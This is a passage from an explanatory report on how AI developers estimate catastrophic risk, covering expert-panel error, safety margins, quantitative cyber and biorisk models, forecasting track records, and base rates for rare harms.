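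Careful use would prevent some mistakes, but a risk matrix with few categories still discards information. Talbot quotes Cox's summary that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. If a developer's highest category began at thousands of deaths, an attack that killed 5,000 people and a pandemic that killed 50 million would get the same severity rating. The developer can avoid this by recording the estimated likelihood and damage beside each rating and using those estimates for close decisions.

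### How often a model would end up on the wrong side

As an illustration with assumed errors, suppose Heron would actually raise the yearly chance of a major grid attack by half a percentage point, which is half the permitted increase. Suppose also that an expert's estimates centre on the true value with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of them lie between a tenth of the true value and ten times it.

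Heron's risk is half the limit, so the expert wrongly puts it over the limit if the estimate is more than twice the true value. Measured in powers of ten, a doubling is a step of 0.30, and the expert's error has a standard deviation of 1. A normally distributed error is that large in the upward direction about 38% of the time, which is the expert's chance of wrongly judging Heron over the limit.

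The error is symmetrical. If Heron's true risk were twice the limit, the expert would have a 38% chance of wrongly clearing it.

A panel can reduce these errors by averaging its estimates in logarithms, so that an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. For *n* experts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the panel's error, in powers of ten, is:

σ = √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

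The table shows the chance that the panel puts a model on the wrong side of the limit when the model's true risk is half or twice that limit.

| Number of experts | If their errors are independent | If their errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 9 | 18% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 34% |

Averaging the estimates of nine independent experts halves the error rate of a single expert, but nine experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 barely improve on one. Each expert's error has an individual component, such as a misread test result, and a component shared with the rest of the panel. Averaging cancels the individual components because some are too high and others too low. It can't remove the shared component, which pushes every estimate in the same direction, however many people the company asks. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of experts would do no better than two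 independent ones.

Colleagues at one company can easily share a blind spot, since they see the same tests and often know the same risk model. For example, Anthropic's safety filter had a gap in its coverage. Anyone who assumed that the filter worked would have underestimated the risk, and adding staff who shared that assumption would not have helped. An outside specialist with different evidence could add more to the panel than dozens of extra employees.

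The percentages depend heavily on the assumed size of the errors, which nobody appears to have measured for catastrophic AI risk. If the standard deviation were a factor of two, a single expert would be wrong about 16% of the time. Changing only the answer scale shifted the clinicians' average estimate by about a factor of two. Models far from the limit are much easier to classify than models near it, so these figures do not predict how often developers make mistakes overall.

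### When a safety margin helps

A developer can allow for errors in risk estimates with a safety margin, adding safeguards when the estimated risk reaches some level below the limit. The margin makes the developer less likely to clear a dangerous model but more likely to restrict a safe one.

Suppose the developer wants at most a 10% chance of clearing a model whose true risk is twice the limit. The table uses the same assumed errors as before to show how low the developer must set the risk level that triggers safeguards, and how often it would then restrict a model whose true risk is half the limit.

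| Panel | Estimate at which safeguards begin | Chance of restricting a model at half the limit | The same chance without a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10% of the limit | 75% | 38% |
| Nine experts, errors correlate at 0.5 | 22% of the limit | 68% | 34% |
| Nine independent experts | 75% of the limit | 30% | 18% |

A better panel allows a smaller margin, which restricts fewer safe models, so a company that pays for independent estimates may recover some of their cost. Unnecessary restrictions also fall mainly on models near the limit. Even with one expert and the widest margin, a model at a thousandth of the limit would have only about a 2% chance of being restricted.

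The case for a margin, like the choice of burden of proof, depends on how much harm each mistake would do. It is strong when safeguards have few drawbacks, and weaker when the only effective safeguard is shelving a model that would speed up medical research. A margin also offers little protection if the whole panel's estimates are off by more than the margin, for instance because nobody has thought of the easiest method of attack.

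The EU's code of practice requires a margin, while Anthropic argued in 2024 that the science was too immature to say how large it should be. The table partly supports that argument, since the right level for safeguards could be 10% or 75% of the limit, depending on how the experts err. But a developer that leaves out the margin and compares its best estimate directly with the limit is treating the release of a dangerous model as no worse than the restriction of a safe one.

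## Expert panels and forecasts about AI

Some researchers have tried to make experts' estimates of AI risk more systematic by setting up structured panels that turn a model's test results into figures for expected harm. Others have collected forecasts about AI and compared them with what happened.

### From a test score to a damage estimate

SaferAI, which scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, has also built quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticises capability thresholds for measuring only the source of a risk. It proposes that developers should be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain mark, they are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. Anyone could then compare that figure with a risk threshold.

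Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They calculate the expected damage from each kind as follows:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. These include getting into a network, moving from one machine to another and stealing data. The researchers drop any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. Every remaining step must succeed, so experts estimate the chance of each one assuming the previous step worked, and the researchers multiply the results. This method ignores partial success,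 such as when an intruder gets in but leaves traces that later help the victim.

The researchers first estimate the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They then use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. From each benchmark, they choose five tasks and rank them by difficulty. For each task, an expert imagines criminals with unrestricted access to a model that can solve that task and all the easier ones, then estimates how factors such as the number of attackers and the chance of success would change.

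Once experts have done this, an analyst can look up the estimated damage for any new model that takes the tests. The experts can also consider models that don't exist yet, which is impossible in a trial with volunteers. But the method depends on the experts to link test scores to real attacks, since, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data establish that link.

### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

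Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business by a group at the third of five skill levels. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A full set was 50 estimates per expert (ten factors at five levels of AI capability), each with a range and written reasons. To save time, the researchers skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

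The experts followed the IDEA protocol, answering alone before and after a group discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The process can take weeks or months for a single scenario, which is a serious obstacle for a company that releases several models a year.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. Part of the difference may come from the scales, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of ransomware gangs has no obvious upper limit.

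Disagreement about quantities matters because the factors multiply. Suppose two experts agree on the chance of success, but one gives figures three times as high for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success. Their estimates of yearly damage will differ by a factor of 27.

A capability test cannot settle this kind of disagreement. It can provide some evidence about how much a model helps each attacker, but much less about how many people will decide to attack once a capable model is available.

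Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. Some experts therefore held unusual views with great confidence. They may have been right, since the group's average can be wrong, but the panel had no seed questions that could show whose confidence was justified.

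Some answers were odd. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

The human panel's distribution of total damage was also heavily skewed, with a few very high values pulling the average above the 75th percentile. A company that compared the average with a risk limit could therefore reach a different decision from one that used the median, even if both relied on the same nine people's answers.

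Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models assume that criminals can get round an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The benchmarks also do not test social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving attackers access. The researchers published the figures anyway so that other specialists could identify exactly where they disagree.

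No better method is generally accepted. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what that is. They list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one obstacle.

### Panels simulated by language models

The nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, more than nine human experts could realistically produce. Murray and colleagues therefore used human experts for one scenario and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight, prompting it to answer as five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's results for implausible values.

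In the ransomware scenario, the simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% too low, the estimate of total damage would be too low by a factor of about 37. The two panels' actual estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

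The simulated experts also produced some results that make little sense. They sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, although that model could by definition solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, their answers implied that the best AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage. This was partly because the estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because the ranges were too narrow.

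An invented example shows how a narrow range can have this effect. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline is 10 to 150 gangs, with 20 most likely. The weighted average is (10 + 4 × 20 + 150) / 6, or 40. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 25 but gives a range of only 15 to 35. The average then falls to 25, even though the expert predicted more gangs.

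Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They hid one published score at a time from AI systems' results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the estimates had relied on prior information about particular AI systems as well as patterns in the scores.

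This is evidence of skill at predicting test scores. The simulated experts were worse at giving ranges, which contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Human experts have the same weakness. The simulated experts gave no confidence level for their ranges, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident they were.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an earlier SaferAI study in which two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the simulated GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5.0 points. But if the two human panels were that far apart, at least one of them was substantially wrong, and the simulated panel's agreement with one cannot show which.

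Agreement with humans therefore shows that a language model can reproduce expert opinion cheaply, but not that the opinion is correct, because the model may have learned from the same reports and made the same assumptions as the experts. Lorenz and Fritz accept that neither agreement nor high benchmark scores can conclusively prove an estimate of a quantity that nobody can observe.

Adding more simulated experts does not solve this problem. In their repeat of the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model gave first answers only 2.4 points apart, and discussion reduced the gap to 0.5 points. The same character played by different models gave answers 4.8 points apart, and discussion barely changed that. Five characters on one model are much like the colleagues in the previous section who share a blind spot. A company that wants its simulated experts' errors to be more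 independent should use several models, and should not mistake close agreement after discussion for certainty.

Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in the questions. According to the briefing for the ransomware study, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was only about the amount paid when a victim did pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' written reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. A company could test its questions this way before putting them to human experts.

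The panels diverged most on distant events. In a repeat of a study on rising sea levels, the simulated panels' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. For 2300, the two simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk also require experts to reason far beyond the available data, so the good results on benchmark scores may be weak evidence about the accuracy of such estimates.

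### What biologists expected from AI

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how this chance would change if AI models gained particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

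| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include measures to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty for companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Based on the median forecasts, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI if companies and governments adopted them. The forecasts would not have accounted for the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filter.

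The virology test, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Experts had therefore misjudged by at least five years when AI would gain an ability that they considered a sign of much greater danger.

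The mistake also affects their estimate of the overall risk. An expert who gave both median answers put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. That expert could have given the match at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already the whole 0.3%. After learning that the match had happened, the expert should have raised the overall estimate to 1.5%, five times the original, without changing any opinion about biology or terrorism.

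Real experts do not seem to have changed their estimates that much. In a later survey by the same institute, begun after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. This is only a loose comparison, because the participants were different and the event was defined slightly more broadly. Still, it suggests that developers should be cautious when an expert says that a future test result would greatly increase the risk. When the result arrives, experts may decide that the test meant less than they had thought.

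### Forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked

The longest record of forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

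Four of those questions were about the abilities of AI systems, which did better each time than most forecasters expected. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
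| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The chance of all four events would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' if the events had been unrelated, but they were closely related. Language models improved at many tasks together, so anyone who failed to foresee this would have been wrong four times for one reason. The results are strong evidence of one large mistake about the pace of progress, and weaker evidence that the forecasters were generally badly calibrated.

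Superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least thirty times the actual amount. A developer therefore can't correct its experts' forecasts by assuming that technology always arrives sooner than forecast.

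Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Such rules work well for unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. Before a developer relies on its specialists' predictions of a model's test scores, it should check that they can beat a line drawn through the previous scores.

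The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk. The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but so far short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer the pessimists or the optimists.

Three years is a long time to wait for answers about AI. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts about AI progress so that it can compare their forecasts with results while the same experts are still taking part.

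### Forecasts of how much AI helps people

Under the frameworks, a threshold determination depends partly on test scores, but also on whether a model gives people significant or meaningful help. Forecasters have erred in the opposite direction on that second question.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The organisers then randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. The participants worked individually for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus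 of a kind used in gene therapy.

Before the wet lab study's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each study group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
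| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it, by a margin that could easily be chance. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. But they expected AI to improve the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double, so the virologists' medians were arguably closer on uplift. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain.

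The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. That range excludes the 15-point gain implied by the overall medians but includes a rise from 6.6% to 12%, which would nearly double a novice's chance of success. Heron's capability threshold was the ability to make a break-in 1.5 times as likely, an effect that a trial of this size could not reliably detect.

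By mid-2025, a model could match top virologists on the written test about fixing experiments, but novices with access to leading models were no more successful in the laboratory. A likely explanation is that novices still have to notice the problem, describe it correctly and carry out the advice by hand. Whatever the reason, an expert who estimates uplift from a written test may be badly wrong, and SaferAI's method relies on experts doing something very similar for cyberattacks.

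METR found a comparable error among programmers in 2025. It had 16 experienced developers list 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, while economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing them, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

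That trial is one reason why METR distrusted Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. But its result applied to early-2025 tools and to people working on code they already knew. When METR tried to update the trial, many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and those who expected to benefit most from it were especially likely to withhold tasks from the study. METR thought AI was probably saving developers time by early 2026 but could not measure the effect reliably. AI companies may have the same difficulty with their own staff, since the people who rely most on a model are the least willing to work without it for a comparison.

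The novice trial also used models that are now more than a year old. After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Their forecasts for the original trial were too high, and only a repeat can show whether the new ones are too low, as they may be.

### A record on capability, almost none on harm

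These errors all concern capability, meaning what AI systems can do or how much they help someone do it. Researchers could identify the errors because a test or trial eventually showed the right answer. Estimates of harm have no such check, and the surveys show that the available evidence has done little to settle them.

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results of the biology trial and surveyed them again. They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change may be sensible, because the outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or from a skilled group that needs little help, but nobody can check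 whether a one-third drop was the right amount.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher. Among the 15 people who had most accurately predicted how novices would perform in the trial, the corresponding figures were 0.01% and 0.725%, which still differ by a factor of more than 70. The ranges were much narrower in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so they may have converged without becoming more accurate.

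Experts and generalists disagree even more about the most extreme outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster at 0.01%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. A regulator that set a limit between these figures could approve or forbid the same activity depending on which group it asked.

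Waiting will not resolve such disagreements soon. The chance of ten years without a major epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without a major epidemic for that outcome to be ten times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

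Experts' estimates of harm are easier to check for cyberattacks, because criminals attack companies every day. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, reviewers will know that the model needs correcting. So far, though, there is little data on losses that investigators can trace to AI. Attackers rarely reveal their failed attempts, and victims often hide successful ones to protect their reputations, so even the number of attacks before AI is uncertain.

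## Base rates for harms that have rarely or never happened

The number of attacks that would happen without AI, which is so uncertain for cybercrime, affects an estimate of risk as much as the model's abilities do:

added risk = baseline × (uplift − 1)

The baseline is the yearly chance of the harm without the model. Uplift is a multiple here, so a fivefold uplift makes the harm five times as likely. The formula works as long as the resulting probabilities are small.

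If the baseline is 0.2% a year, a fivefold uplift adds 0.8 percentage points. If the baseline is 1.92%, the same uplift adds 7.7 points. Heron, the invented model, was allowed to add at most one point, so its developer could release it in the first case but not in the second, even though the model's test results were the same in both. The baseline also determines where the capability threshold belongs. A one-point limit permits a sixfold uplift at the lower baseline but only a 1.5-fold uplift at the higher one.

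Trials with volunteers measure only the uplift. Raman and colleagues suggest that such trials are common for biological and chemical weapons because reliable estimates of the risk itself are lacking. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly reports experts' concern that variable data and the role of hands-on laboratory skill make it hard to establish credible baselines in biology.

### What fifty years without an event can show

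Statisticians have several better ways to handle a record with no events than dividing the number of events by the number of years. If a type of attack has not happened in 50 years, that division gives a baseline of zero, which would mean that no model could ever add any risk.

One way to estimate the chance of a harm that has never happened is to find the highest yearly chance that is still reasonably consistent with the record. If the chance were 5.8%, 50 years in a row without the harm would happen only 5% of the time, because 0.942<sup>50</sup> is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 6%, though the true chance could be far lower. Dividing three by the number of years gives nearly the same bound.

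If a harm has not occurred in 50 years, Laplace's rule gives a best guess of 1/52, or 1.9%, for its annual probability. The rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which assumes that every probability from 0% to 100% was equally likely before looking at the record. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, starts with more weight near 0% and 100%, so years without an event lower the estimate faster. It adds a half to the events and one to the years, which gives 0.5/51, or about 1%.

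| Method | Yearly baseline after 50 clear years | Rise from a fivefold uplift | Clear years needed to keep the rise within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 5.8% | 23 points | about 1,200 |
| Laplace's rule | 1.9% | 7.7 points | about 400 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.0% | 3.9 points | about 200 |

Nobody has 200 years of relevant records on terrorism or computer crime. Under any of these methods, the fact that an attack has never happened would not be enough for a developer with a one-point limit to clear a model with a fivefold uplift.

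The two best guesses may well be too high. With no data, both formulas give a 50% chance of the event each year, which is absurd for an engineered epidemic. An expert who knows how difficult such an attack is can reasonably choose a lower baseline, but that estimate depends more on the expert's reasons than on the record, so the reasons need checking. All three methods also assume that the chance has stayed constant. If equipment became much cheaper halfway through the period, the earlier years are weak evidence about the chance today.

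### Which past cases to count

When past cases exist, analysts have to decide which ones are comparable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, collected counts of biological attacks by terrorists and states. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a narrower class of people who would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, and assumed about two such cases in 30 years.

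| Reference class | Recorded cases | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All bioterrorism incidents, 1972–2014 | 42 | about 1 a year |
| Use or possible use by states, 1915–2000 | 18 | about 21% |
| People who might have sought an epidemic weapon, about 30 years | 2 | about 7% |
| Bioterrorism incidents that killed anyone, 1972–2014 | 1 | about 2% |
| Bioterrorism that started a deadly epidemic, 1972–2014 | 0 | 1.1% (Jeffreys) to 2.2% (Laplace) |

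The rates differ by a factor of up to about 90. Many of the 42 bioterrorism incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties, and the only deaths were the five caused by the 2001 anthrax letters. The whole list is too broad for a threshold about novices causing an epidemic. State use is also a poor match, because a government has laboratories and staff that a novice lacks.

Even a well-matched reference class needs adjustment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved the figure for state use to about 10%, because most cases came before the treaty banning biological weapons and many happened during wars between great powers. This is sensible, but the data don't show that the right correction is a half rather than a tenth. If they had counted weapons programmes instead of attacks, the rate would have been close to 100%, since at least one state had a programme in most years of the last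 century.

Researchers who count the same class of event can get different totals. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, or about four a year. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, or about 0.7 a year.

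The base rate also depends on the period chosen. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 incidents, an average of about seven a year. But there were 32 in 2016 and only three to five a year by the end of the period, so an analyst could defend a baseline of 32, seven or four.

Records also miss attempts that police stopped or attackers abandoned. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists thought that more than ten people a year intended to use it. These hidden attempts hardly affect the baseline for successful attacks, because successful attacks are difficult to conceal. They become important if AI removes the obstacle that made them fail. If a model gave every attempt a 10% chance of success, 0.3 attempts a year would lead to about one successful attack every 33 years,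 while ten attempts a year would lead to about one every year.

### The case against probabilities for AI catastrophe

The most extreme harms may have no comparable cases from which to calculate a base rate. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI is such a harm, and that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology, 2024).

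The essay considers different ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but the essay argues that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which nobody has seen hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for how technology and governments will develop.

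Without a base rate, forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can greatly exaggerate rare risks and still have an excellent track record, so a good track record does not make up for the lack of a base rate. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart by their overall scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

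This is less of an obstacle if a researcher checks only the low forecasts. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see this only about one time in twenty. But accuracy on ordinary rare events might not carry over to AI catastrophe, so the lack of comparable cases remains the harder problem.

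The essay's conclusion also depends on the political principle that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict AI development therefore have to give reasons beyond a forecast of, say, 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They do not object to companies using such forecasts, or to forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check. But California can now fine a company for violating its own framework, so a company's private estimate can have legal consequences.

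A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would make matters worse. The reader thought that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the related point that doubt about a very small risk estimate usually raises it. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a yearly risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the risk is one in a thousand. The average is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the analyst's original figure. The 10% is itself a guess, so this calculation would not persuade someone who rejects guessed probabilities.

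### Splitting a scenario into steps

Most company thresholds concern narrower harms than extinction, such as an epidemic started by a terrorist. There are data on some of the steps that lead to these harms, even if the final event has never happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends revising the estimate for each step as test results and incidents come in.

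Righetti did this for an epidemic caused by a "lone wolf", meaning up to five people acting without a larger organisation. The model multiplies the number of people with enough education and money by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could get past real-world obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies this by the chance that the virus starts an epidemic and by the number of deaths if it does.

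Official statistics give a reasonable figure for the number of people with the relevant degrees and wealth. Righetti used near misses as well as successes to estimate the effect of real-world obstacles. A database of terrorism with unconventional weapons records 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent, of which ten succeeded.

The number of people who would try is much harder to estimate. Past cases involving unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while a comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggests 0.1. Any error at this step carries directly into the final figure. Splitting the scenario into steps therefore doesn't remove the reference class problem, but it divides it into smaller problems and shows reviewers which is the hardest.

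Righetti put the baseline at 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%). The risk would rise to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI helped people plan attacks and enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The best estimate of the increase, 0.85 percentage points, would be just within a one-point limit, but the upper end of the range would be far above it. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the draft gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%, although its figures may have influenced them.

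The extra risk amounts to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion and compares with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's definition describes how bad an event would be, while Righetti's figure is an average over many years, most of which would have no deaths.

The model also shows why uplift usually differs between groups. In this scenario, AI doubles the share of biologists with laboratory doctorates who could make the virus, from 20% to 40%, and raises the share of science graduates who could from 1% to 11%. The total risk rises about sevenfold, so a trial that recruited only biologists would have badly underestimated the increase.

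Researchers can also estimate the chance of an unseen event by extrapolating from smaller ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite research on chemical and biological terrorism in which attacks became about three times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths. At one attack a year, this pattern implies a 0.3% yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people. But the calculation assumes that every attack kills someone, whereas only one of their 42 bioterrorism incidents did. Starting from one fatal attack in 43 years lowers the figure to about 0.007%. The pattern may also not hold for attacks larger than any observed so far.

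A stepwise model covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past ones. It proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, but that exercise is no precedent for the harder task of estimating how likely an event is. The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model, but nobody has yet shown that the method produces accurate estimates for AI.

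### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two measures that separate randomness from ignorance.

Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. You know at least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble those you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

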